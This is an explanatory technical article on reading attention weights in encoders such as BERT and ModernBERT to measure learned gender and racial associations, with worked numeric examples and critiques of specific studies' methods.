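# Using encoder attention distributions to check what a language model has learned about social groups

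## How encoders compute attention, and why it was read for signs of stereotypes

An encoder is a language model, or part of one, that reads a whole text at once and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its surroundings. It builds these vectors with attention, in which each word draws on the others in different proportions. Anyone who can run the model can record these proportions, so researchers have compared how much an occupation word draws on "she" and on "he", and have taken differences as signs of what the model learned about social groups. Whether this interpretation is justified depends a good deal on how the proportions arise.

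### From a sentence to 144 matrices

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design most language models now use, as a machine translation system with two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence, and every position in it can attend to every other position. The decoder writes the translation one piece at a time, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Further attention layers let the decoder use the encoder's vectors.

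Developers soon used the encoder and decoder separately. Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is only an encoder, OpenAI's GPT-2 is only a decoder, and models such as T5 and BART keep both. The difference matters when reading attention, because "nurse" can attend to a "she" later in the sentence in an encoder but not in a decoder.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT broke up about 8 percent of the words in the study's data. BERT also adds special tokens to its input. A classification marker (CLS) goes at the start, and its final vector represents the whole text in classification tasks. A separator marker (SEP) goes at the end and between two texts. These tokens don't represent words, yet over half of BERT's attention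 in layers 6 to 10 went to separators when Clark and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia passages.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. The training data had no labels for what pronouns refer to or which jobs women do, so whatever BERT learned about these came from regularities in the text.

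The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. For each input, each head produces an attention matrix with one row for every token that attends and one column for every token that receives attention. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 matrices for a single sentence. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384.

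Most of the work on attention and stereotypes concerns models of about this age. The field has since moved largely to decoders, as *Seq vs Seq* (2025) recounts, but *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) describes encoders as still central to many applications. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT have replaced BERT in some of its roles. Encoders also perform well for their size. In *mmBERT* (2025), the small decoder Gemma 3 270M scored 69.0 on a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, well below even the smaller of the two mmBERT encoders.

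### One attention computation, with numbers

A head begins with one vector per token. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token. The query of the attending token and the key of the receiving token settle how much attention passes between them. The value is what the receiving token contributes. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation in one line:

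Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Each entry of QKᵀ is the score for a pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Vectors with many entries tend to give large dot products, so dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and every row sums to 1.

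Take the three tokens "women write code" and a head with d = 4 (the numbers are invented, and special tokens are left aside). Suppose the query of "code" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "women", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "write" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "code". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same steps with a query of (0, 2, 0, 0) for "women" and (2, 0, 0, 0) for "write" fill in the rest of the matrix:

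| Attending token | Weight to "women" | Weight to "write" | Weight to "code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| write | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| code | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In the last step, the head multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds the results. If the values are (1, 0) for "women", (0, 1) for "write" and (1, 1) for "code", the head's output for "code" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the new vectors.

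Two properties of the matrix affect comparisons between groups. First, it is not symmetric. The weight from "code" to "women" is 0.67, while the weight from "women" to "code" is 0.42, so a study has to state which direction it measured. Second, the weights in each row sum to 1, so changing one key can change the weights on the other words. If "men" replaces "women" and its key has a dot product of 2 with the query of "code" instead of 4, the row for "code" becomes 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The weight from "code" to "write" rises from 0.24 to 0.42, although neither the query of "code" nor the key of "write" has changed.

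A decoder would do the same arithmetic, but would first set every score for a later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of 0. The row for "women" would then be 1, 0, 0, so the matrix would no longer show any link from "women" forward to "code".

### Associations, stereotypes and ways of measuring them without attention

A learned association is a statistical link that a model acquires in training between a social group and a word or trait. It may be harmless or even accurate. If more nurses in the training text are women, a model that predicts words well will tend to link "nurse" with "she". A stereotype is a fixed generalization about a group. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, reserve the term for negative generalizations and give the link between "Muslim" and "terrorist" as an example. Nemani, Joel and colleagues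 (2023), in *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, use it for people's mental picture of a group, favorable or not. The wider definition fits the research on attention better, since much of it concerns occupations, and linking a group to an occupation such as nursing is not negative in itself. Under either definition, finding an association in a model does not establish whether it harms anyone.

Two common ways of measuring such associations make no use of attention weights. One compares distances between vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modeled on a psychological test of how readily people pair concepts. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, such as career words and family words, it computes

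s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the means run over the words a in A and b in B. The test then asks whether this quantity is larger for one group's words than for the other's. Using word vectors trained on web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of associations known from human subjects, including the link between gender and careers.

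Those vectors were fixed, one per word, whereas an encoder gives a word a different vector in every sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts the words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and compares the vectors of whole sentences. For men's and women's names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for simple averages of older word vectors and 0.08 for BERT. May and colleagues warned against concluding that BERT was less biased, because the test can detect an association but cannot rule one out. The results were also inconsistent. In BERT, the test found a highly significant association between gender and math versus art (p = 0.00001) but no significant association between gender and science versus art (p = 0.14), though the two comparisons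 probe nearly the same stereotype.

The other way is to hide a word and record the probabilities the model assigns to candidate words. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, hid the pronoun in "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". They then hid "programmer" as well, to measure the probability of "he" without the occupation, and took the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Their bias score is this value for "he" minus the value for "she". If "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.20 to 0.15, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, and the score is log 1.5 − log 0.75, or about 0.69.

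Kurita and colleagues ran both methods on BERT for five associations, including gender with career and family. The vector test found none significant at the 1 percent level, while the probability test found all five. So whether the same model seemed to hold any of these associations depended on the test. Neither test locates the step at which an encoder combines a group word with an occupation, which attention appeared to do.

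### The first readings

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable, and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. Clark and colleagues went further and called attention "naturally interpretable", because a weight is how much one word counts in computing another word's next vector. By then, researchers disagreed about whether the weights also explain a model's output. Two studies from 2019 used attention weights to study gender.

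In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. One classifier used attention but was a recurrent network rather than a transformer, so it read each text word by word, in both directions. It gave each token a single weight, which produced one row of weights per biography rather than a matrix. The researchers trained it on the full texts and again after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", to test whether the second version relied on other clues to gender.

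To find words that might reveal gender, the researchers trained a separate network to predict it from biographies with names and pronouns removed. The network was right 68.2 percent of the time. They added up the attention it gave to each word, and "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest totals across repeated runs. They then plotted the occupation classifier's weights on these words. Removing names and pronouns increased the weight on "women" in every occupation. The weights on "wife" and "husband" also increased, but by less.

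De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably used such words as stand-ins for gender. That is plausible, but part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the weights in a biography sum to 1 and deleting tokens leaves more for the rest. If names and pronouns had held a fifth of the attention, the remaining words would gain a quarter on average even with unchanged scores. The published plots cover only gendered words, and a neutral word for comparison would have shown how much of the rise comes from this effect. The effect does not explain a second result. When both versions were given biographies with the pronouns left in, the one trained without pronouns gave "she" more attention than the other did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed this to the network's underlying word vectors, which already contained information about "she".

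The classifier also gave "women" some weight in occupations where it recognized men and women about equally well, so attention to a gendered word did not always coincide with unequal results. To study the output, the study used other measurements, such as swapping the pronouns and removing first names, which changed 4.6 percent of this classifier's predictions.

The example that tied attention to stereotypes in transformers came from *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), which describes a program that draws attention weights as lines between words. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model continued as if "She" were the nurse and "He" were the doctor, writing in the second case that he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack. In an attention head that seemed to link pronouns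 to the people they stand for, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

GPT-2 is a decoder, but that makes no difference here because both occupations come before the pronoun. The example is limited because it covers only one sentence and one of 144 heads, chosen because its pattern was telling. Vig did not test the reversed sentence, "The nurse asked the doctor a question", so the position of the two nouns could explain some of the pattern, though not the contrast between "She" and "He". An earlier version of the work, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, inferred that the model was "heavily influenced by its perception of gender". The later version omits that sentence and says only that the model "may encode gender bias".

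Both studies illustrated what attention might reveal, but neither tested whether attention weights measure stereotypes. Clark and colleagues ran a related test, though not on gender, by scoring a BERT attention head that seemed to link mentions of the same person or thing on a labeled collection of texts. It picked a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a rule that matches identical head words and 27 percent for choosing the nearest mention. Vig did not score the attention head he highlighted in this way or compare it with a baseline.

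## From attention matrices to one number per group

Vig compared single weights in one head. Summarizing a whole model in one number requires combining many more weights, since BERT-base produces 20,736 attention weights for one sentence of 12 tokens and a study may use thousands of sentences. Researchers usually average the weights for each group and subtract one average from the other. Several choices in this calculation can create a difference between groups or hide one.

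### Extracting the matrices and finding the words

A common starting point is Transformers, a Hugging Face software library that runs openly available models and can return their attention weights. According to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT*, the library's documentation for that encoder, the weights come as one block of numbers per layer, indexed by input, head, attending token and receiving token, and are recorded after the softmax. The model needs no further training. For example, *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), a study of sentence structure, ran sentences through BERT as it was and saved all of its attention matrices.

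The next step is to find two words in each sentence. The group word names or marks a social group, such as "she" or "Muslim". The target word, such as an occupation or a trait, is the one being tested for a link to the group. In "the nurse said she was tired", the target word is "nurse" and the group word is "she". In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, a study of translation models, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) searched each sentence for five pronouns (he, she, him, her, his) and used the dataset's annotations to locate the occupation. Ordinary text needs more rules because a sentence may contain several occupations or pronouns. In *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) used the last occupation when a sentence had several, and added up the weights on all pronouns of the same gender.

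### Merging word pieces

A tokenizer may split either word into pieces, so the researcher has to convert weights between pieces into weights between words. For a split word, Clark and colleagues add up the weights its pieces receive and average the weights its pieces give, so every word's row still sums to 1.

The rule for combining the pieces of a name matters most when the tokenizer splits one group's name and leaves the other whole. Suppose "nurse" gives attention weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 to the three pieces of one name, and 0.09 to another name that is a single token. Summing the pieces gives 0.09 for both names. Averaging them would give only 0.03 for the first name, and using the first piece alone, as *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* does to pick a vector for each word, would give 0.04. Averaging or using the first piece would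 therefore produce a group difference that comes from the tokenizer.

Manna and colleagues average attention over a word's pieces. This does little harm with pronouns, because tokenizers usually keep "he" and "she" whole, but it could distort a comparison of religious or national groups. Summing has a weakness too, because a head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would give a three-piece name three times the weight of a one-piece name. It is safest to choose group words with the same number of tokens.

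### Direction and special tokens

Because an attention matrix is not symmetric, the researcher also has to choose a direction. The weight from "nurse" to "she", which Manna and colleagues use, measures how much the model draws on the pronoun when it updates "nurse". The weight from "she" to "nurse" measures how much the model draws on the occupation when it updates the pronoun, as in Vig's example.

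Attention between two words can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Clark and colleagues tested both directions for grammatical relations, such as an adjective and its noun. For all but one of the relations they list, the best head attended from the dependent word to the word it depends on. Changing the group also affects the two directions differently. In the first layer, replacing "she" with "he" changes only one key in the row of "nurse", but it changes the query used for the pronoun's entire row. In later layers, the replacement may have changed every vector in the sentence.

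Special tokens can take up more than half of a head's attention. A researcher can keep them in the matrix, delete their rows and columns, or delete them and rescale each row so that it sums to 1 again. Clark and colleagues ignored them when they looked up which word each word attended to most, and found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. The choice can matter more for an average. Suppose the attention from "nurse" is 0.10 to "she" and 0.60 to special tokens, while in the matching sentence it is 0.10 to "he" and 0.50 to special tokens. Without rescaling, the weights for "she" and "he" are equal. With rescaling, they become 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for "she" and 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 for "he", so "nurse" appears to have a stronger link to "she". Both calculations are legitimate, since one gives a share of all attention and the other a share of the attention that goes to actual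 words. But a difference that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about the group word, because it depends on how much attention went to special tokens.

### The general formula

Let A_h(i, j) be the weight that token i gives to token j in head h. Let T be the tokens of the target word and G those of the group word. For one sentence x and one head, the weight from the target word to the group word is

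w_h(x) = (1/|T|) Σ_{i in T} Σ_{j in G} A_h(i, j),

where |T| is the number of pieces in the target word. The average for group g, over its N sentences and all H heads in all layers, is

M_g = (1/(N·H)) Σ_x Σ_h w_h(x),

and the attention difference between groups a and b is

D = M_a − M_b.

For the opposite direction, T and G change places. Any rescaling for special tokens comes before the first step.

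The order of averaging matters only when some sentences contribute more pairs of words than others. Suppose one sentence has a single pair with a weight of 0.20 and another has three pairs with weights of 0.04 each. Averaging within each sentence first gives 0.12, while pooling all four pairs gives 0.08. Pooling lets long sentences with many pronouns dominate the result, so averaging within sentences first is usually better.

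### Why the average over all pairs is always 1/n

Averaging the whole matrix, instead of searching for particular words, can't show whether the model attends more strongly in sentences about one group, because the mean depends only on the number of tokens. In an input of n tokens, each of the n rows sums to 1, so all n² weights sum to n and their mean is n/n² = 1/n. The invented matrix for "women write code" has a mean of 1/3, and so would the matrix for "men write code". This holds for every head and layer, whether or not the model is trained, so averaging over more heads and layers doesn't help.

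The mean attention weight changes with sentence length, from 0.125 for 8 tokens to 0.111 for 9. "The nurse said she was tired" has 8 tokens, counting a special token at each end. If "nurse" were replaced by a group word that splits into two tokens, the sentence would have 9 tokens and the mean would be 0.014 lower. This difference would be the same in every such pair of sentences, so it would be highly significant in a statistical test even though it comes only from the extra token.

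Dropping the special tokens makes the problem harder to see. If m ordinary tokens remain and they give an average share s of their attention to special tokens, the mean over the remaining pairs is (1 − s)/m. For six ordinary tokens, this is 0.083 when s is 0.5 and 0.067 when s is 0.6. When sentences are equally long, a difference in this mean between groups reflects only how much attention went to the special tokens, but it can be mistaken for a finding about the groups. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 brings the mean back to exactly 1/m.

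A group difference can therefore appear only in chosen pairs or in the way the weights spread within the matrix. Researchers studying other topics also choose pairs. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, identifies heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, such a head attends from the second A to B. Each head's score is its average weight on pairs of this kind.

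Averaging down a column is also informative because columns, unlike rows, have no fixed total. The result is the average attention a token receives, which can differ between "she" and "he". Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) computed such column averages for 67 decoders in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They also measured each head's total contribution. With plain weights, every head's total would have been 1, by the same arithmetic as above. They multiplied each weight by the size of the vector that the head passes on from the token, which is the only reason the totals differ between heads.

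### Differences that cancel between heads

Choosing the right pairs doesn't remove the risk in averaging over heads. Suppose head A gives the group word 0.20 for one group and 0.10 for the other, while head B gives it 0.02 and 0.08:

| | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 | +0.02 |

The average suggests a slight lean toward the first group, although one head leans strongly that way and the other clearly leans the opposite way. Averaging can also dilute differences. If head A were the only one of BERT-base's 144 heads to differ, the average difference would be 0.10/144, or about 0.0007.

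Attention heads in real models can lean in opposite directions. In the encoder of NLLB-200, a system that translates between 200 languages, Manna and colleagues found some heads that responded more to feminine pronouns and others that responded more to masculine ones. They could see this because they averaged over sentences but not over heads.

One way to keep all the heads is to treat their weights as a list. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) does this in a study of grammar, where each ordered pair of tokens has a vector with one entry for every head in every layer. But among 144 heads, about seven would pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance alone, so a head that stands out needs to be confirmed on new sentences. Another option is to average the absolute differences across heads, which gives 0.08 in the example above. This average is almost never zero, even when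 the groups do not differ, so it needs to be compared with the value obtained by assigning the sentences to groups at random.

The results of Maiorca and colleagues suggest another reason to keep heads separate. They averaged attention over heads, ranked the tokens of each text by attention received, and compared the rankings between models. The average correlation between one model and the consensus of the others was 0.87, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different text. So the head-averaged profile depended mostly on the text and little on the model. How a model divided its attention among heads depended mostly on the model, with a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the texts for the same model and 0.37 between models of different designs. These models were decoders, and the averages covered all attending tokens rather than a chosen pair, so the result may not carry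 over fully to comparisons of groups in encoders. If it does, a head-averaged difference would be a poor way to tell whether one model has stronger associations than another.

Software still commonly averages attention over all layers and heads. *Attention Atlas*, an interactive program for inspecting BERT and GPT-2, does this to score how much one sentence attends to another. It leaves out attention to special tokens and presents the result as a share between 0 and 1. This share depends on sentence length. If the second sentence holds 12 of the 18 ordinary tokens, a model that spread its attention evenly would give it 0.67. A long description of one group would thus score higher than a short description of another, even without any learned association. The program, which comes from a master's thesis, also displays each head's matrix and can correlate individual heads with the output of a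 separate classifier that marks words as stereotypes, generalizations or unfair language.

### Alternatives to the mean

The mean weight on a chosen pair uses only one entry of a row, but other measures use the whole row. The table shows several of these whole-row measures for the invented example in which "men" replaces "women" and the row for "code" changes from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

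| Measure | With "women" | With "men" | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all nine pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Weight from "code" to the group word | 0.67 | 0.42 | |
| Entropy of the row for "code" | 0.83 | 1.02 | |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | | | 0.03 |
| Correlation | | | 0.71 |

Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. It is calculated as −Σ p log p over the weights p in a row. It ranges from 0, when one token gets all the weight, to log n, when all n tokens get equal weight (1.10 for three tokens, with natural logarithms). In the last layer of BERT, Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 for the token at the start of the text, in passages of up to 128 tokens. An even spread over 49 tokens would give about the same value. In the example, "code" spreads its attention more widely when the sentence is about men. But entropy doesn't show which word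 gained or lost weight, and its maximum rises with length, which is a mild form of the problem with the all-pairs mean.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the entropy of the two rows' entry-by-entry average, minus the mean of their own entropies. It is 0 for identical rows and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Its square root is often used as a distance. Clark and colleagues used the divergence to compare pairs of heads on the same text, and found that heads in the same layer tend to be close together. To compare groups, one would hold the head fixed and change the text. The divergence picks up any change in the row, including one that an average over pairs would miss. However, it has no sign, so it doesn't show which group has the stronger link to the target word. It also counts a change in attention to a period as much as an equal change in attention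 to "she".

Correlation compares the pattern of weights and ignores their overall level. If special tokens took half of the attention from every other word, the correlation among those words would stay the same. This helps when special tokens are a nuisance, but it also means correlation can't detect a general weakening of attention. Two sentences that differ in one word will usually correlate strongly anyway, because many heads attend by position. Maiorca and colleagues therefore subtracted the average for each position in the text before comparing rankings.

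Divergence and correlation require the entries of the two rows to correspond, and they no longer do when one group word is split into more tokens than the other. Merging tokens into words solves this for sentences that are otherwise identical. Maiorca and colleagues, whose models used different tokenizers, assigned each token's value to the characters it covers and compared the values character by character.

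A single weight is hard to interpret without a baseline, usually 1/n, the weight each word would get if attention were spread evenly over n words. The sentences in Manna and colleagues' study had about 13 words, so they looked for heads that gave the pronoun well over 1/13, or about 0.08. This baseline is probably too high for ordinary words in a model where special tokens take a large share of the attention. If special tokens took half, the average for each of 13 words would be about 0.04. The baseline also ignores position. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT that give more than half of their attention to the token just before or just after. In such a head, a group word in the right place next to the target would get far more than 1/n regardless of its meaning. Comparing weights with 1/n can therefore help to find heads worth examining, but showing that a head responds to the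 group requires a comparison with another group word in the same position.

### Local windows and missing matrices in recent encoders

These procedures were developed on BERT, in which every layer lets each token attend to the whole input and the standard code returned every attention weight. Newer encoders differ in both respects. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens instead of BERT's 512. To save computation, ModernBERT lets each token attend to the entire text only in every third layer. In the other layers, a token can attend only within a 128-token window, about 64 tokens on either side.

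If the target word and the group word are 100 tokens apart, their weight in the windowed layers is zero because each lies outside the other's window. Including those layers in the average shrinks any difference by about two thirds, so a mean weight of 0.03 in the remaining layers would become roughly 0.01. Comparing a group word close to the target with one farther away would be worse, because distance alone would produce a difference. Averaging only over layers in which the two words can attend to each other fixes this. The uniform baseline also needs adjusting, because in a long text an even spread within the window gives about 1/128 per token rather than 1/n. The same limit applies to the classification marker at the start of the text. A test sentence of a dozen words fits inside the window, so none of this affects it.

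The second change is in the software. Standard attention code writes the full matrix to memory. FlashAttention, a faster method that ModernBERT's developers used in all its layers, produces the same output but leaves no matrix to read. It works through the matrix in small blocks, keeping a running maximum and a running total for each row, and discards each block's scores after adding its contribution to the output. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the final weights depend on a total known only after the last block, when the earlier scores are already gone.

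In the Transformers library, a researcher can usually get the full attention matrix by changing a setting. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the available methods, which include fast ones that avoid building the matrix and a basic one, called "eager", that builds it. Short sentences need very little memory. The base version of ModernBERT has 22 layers of 12 heads, so a 12-token sentence yields about 38,000 attention weights. An 8,192-token document would yield 17.7 billion, or about 71 gigabytes at four bytes each. Researchers studying long documents therefore have to save only the rows they need, or process one layer at a time.

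DeBERTa, another encoder family that followed BERT, poses a further difficulty because its attention scores add two terms for the tokens' relative position to the usual product of query and key. Its weights therefore reflect distance more directly than BERT's. FlashAttention could not handle these terms, so DeBERTa relied on slower code for some time. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a fast version for DeBERTa that, like FlashAttention, computes the scores block by block and does not keep the matrix.

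Blum and colleagues offer a compromise for large decoders in commercial use with FlashInspect, a program that runs at nearly the speed of FlashAttention but exports only the weights above a chosen threshold. It suits tasks that depend on a few large weights, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, but the threshold can distort group comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05, head B in the example above would lose its weight of 0.02 for the first group and keep its weight of 0.08 for the second. Counting the missing weight as zero would change that head's difference from −0.06 to −0.08 and lower the average difference over the two heads from 0.02 to 0.01.

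## Comparing sentences that differ only in the group named

Ordinary sentences about women and men differ in length, topic and word order as well as in the group word, and all of these affect attention. Researchers therefore construct inputs in which only the group changes. Three studies did this with BERT between 2021 and 2023. Li and colleagues swapped the pronouns in Wikipedia sentences. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, replaced words such as "women" with "men". Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, wrote the names of several groups after the same sentence.

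### Swapping the pronouns in Wikipedia sentences

Li and colleagues searched more than two million Wikipedia sentences, part of BERT's training text, for sentences with pronouns of both genders and an occupation. They found 60,548. In one of them, "she" accompanied "him" on stage before becoming a nurse. For each sentence they added up the attention weights from the occupation to the male pronouns, T_m, and to the female pronouns, T_f, and computed

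b = (T_m − T_f) / √(T_m² + T_f²).

This value lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the male pronouns receive more attention. Li and colleagues then swapped the gender of every pronoun, computed the value again as b′, and multiplied the two. They counted a positive product as gender bias.

The swap is there because "nurse" might attend to "she" for reasons unrelated to gender. In the example, "she" is the subject of the sentence and the person who became a nurse. After the swap, "he" has that role. The table shows two invented heads:

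| Head | Weights to "she", "him" | b | After the swap, weights to "he", "her" | b′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the female pronoun | 0.08, 0.04 | −0.45 | 0.05, 0.07 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Favors the subject | 0.08, 0.04 | −0.45 | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

If "nurse" attends more to the female pronoun in both versions, both values are negative and their product is positive. If "nurse" attends more to the subject, the swap changes the sign of the value and the product is negative. A positive product therefore means that "nurse" attended more to the same gender in both versions.

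To work out what product chance would produce, let g be half the sum of b and b′, and p half their difference. Then g is the part of the preference that depends on gender, and p is the part that depends on position in the sentence. Since b = g + p and b′ = g − p, their product is g² − p². For the head that favors the female pronoun, g is −0.34 and p is −0.11, so the product is again 0.10.

If the weights were pure noise, g and p would be equally large on average, about half of all sentences would have a positive product, and the mean would be close to zero. A positive product in one sentence is therefore not evidence of a gender preference. In real heads, position and grammar strongly influence the weights, which makes p larger, so a head with no gender preference would usually have a negative mean. A positive mean over thousands of sentences is therefore fairly good evidence of a gender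 preference. But a negative mean shows only that position mattered more than gender, so Li and colleagues were not justified in taking negative means as a sign that there was no bias.

Squaring g also removes its sign, so the score doesn't show which gender a head favors. A head that favors "she" with every occupation, from nurse to engineer, gets the same kind of positive score as a head that links nurses with women and engineers with men, though only the second pattern matches a stereotype about occupations. Reporting g separately for each occupation would distinguish the two, but Li and colleagues pooled all occupations. *GRADIEND* (2025), which describes a different way of finding gender features in a model, notes another limitation, which is that the method compares heads but gives no overall score for comparing models.

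### What the detectors inside BERT measured

The published results do not come from BERT's own attention weights. Li and colleagues wanted to know where in the model the gender preference arises, so they placed detectors at several points: after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into their first vectors, and in every layer at the queries, the keys, the values, the averaged values and the layer's final output. Each detector is a small attention computation in which identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, replace the learned matrices for queries and keys. If X holds the vectors at some point in the model, the detector computes

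softmax(XXᵀ/√d).

The score for "nurse" and "she" is thus the dot product of their two vectors at that point. When the detector is placed at the queries, it compares the query of "nurse" with the query of "she", whereas BERT itself compares the query of "nurse" with the key of "she". The detectors measure how similar two vectors are, so they are closer to the vector tests of Caliskan and May than to a reading of attention.

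The mean product was largest at the queries and keys and much smaller at the values. It was negative after the head had averaged the values, and higher again at the layer's output. Li and colleagues concluded that the matrices that produce queries and keys introduce most of the gender bias.

The sizes of these means are hard to compare because they depend on the lengths of the vectors. In a softmax, the ratio of two weights is e raised to the difference between their scores. If the scores for "she" and "he" differ by 0.2, the ratio is 1.22. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the dot products, raising the difference to 0.8 and the ratio to 2.23. The queries and keys could therefore have larger products because their vectors are longer, even if the model distinguished the genders no better. Length can't turn a negative product into a positive one in a single sentence, so the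 change of sign after averaging is more informative than the ranking of the matrices. Scaling all vectors to the same length before each detector would have removed the problem.

### Replacing "women" with "men"

Yang and colleagues examined BERT's own attention weights. They reasoned that "women are emotional" and "men are emotional" have the same structure, so the attention from "emotional" to the group word should be nearly equal unless the head has learned an association. They measured the difference between the two weights because a high weight alone can be harmless. For example, a head that links gendered words with other words may help the model work out whom a pronoun refers to.

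Before comparing any sentences, they sorted the heads with the help of SEAT, the test that compares vectors for signs of association. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how quickly the absolute SEAT effect size changes as m changes:

score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m.

A positive score means that turning the head down slightly would weaken the association SEAT measures. For gender, Yang and colleagues used 222 pairs of feminine and masculine words and 84 gender-stereotyped words, in sentences from news commentary. Most of BERT's 144 heads scored near zero, and 45 had positive scores. In a separate test, they switched heads off altogether.

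For the comparison itself, they took sentences from TheRedPill, a Reddit forum whose posts contain many gender stereotypes. Each sentence had exactly one group word and one target word stereotypically linked to it. They replaced the group word with its counterpart and left the rest unchanged. For each pair of sentences and each head, the attention difference was

d = w(original) − w(replaced),

where w is the weight from the target word to the group word. A one-tailed t-test then checked whether the mean of d was above zero over 500 pairs. They did the same for race, with words such as "black", "white" and "criminal", and for gender in the decoder GPT-2.

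| Model and group | Heads with a positive score | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | t = 3.182, p < 0.001 | t = −1.478, p = 0.93 |
| GPT-2, gender | t = 2.897, p < 0.005 | t = 0.213, p = 0.42 |
| BERT, race | t = 2.324, p < 0.05 | t = −0.107, p = 0.54 |

In all three cases, the heads selected with SEAT gave more attention to the group word in the original sentence, and the other heads showed no significant difference. This is better evidence than an attention difference found by searching through heads. Yang and colleagues selected the heads using one kind of text and measurement and tested them using another, so the selection did not guarantee the result. They also pooled the heads into two sets, so they ran two tests instead of 144.

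The effects are small, however. Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives the mean difference in standard deviations, which is 0.14 for gender in BERT and 0.10 for race. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a mean of 0.14 would put the original sentence ahead in about 56 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The contrast between the two sets of heads is also less certain for race than the table suggests. One significant and one nonsignificant result do not by themselves show that the sets differ. If both sets of differences were equally variable and independent, the test statistic for the contrast would be (2.324 + 0.107)/√2, or 1.72, which is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. For gender in BERT it would be 3.30. The heads for race were also chosen using only three pairs of group words and ten target words.

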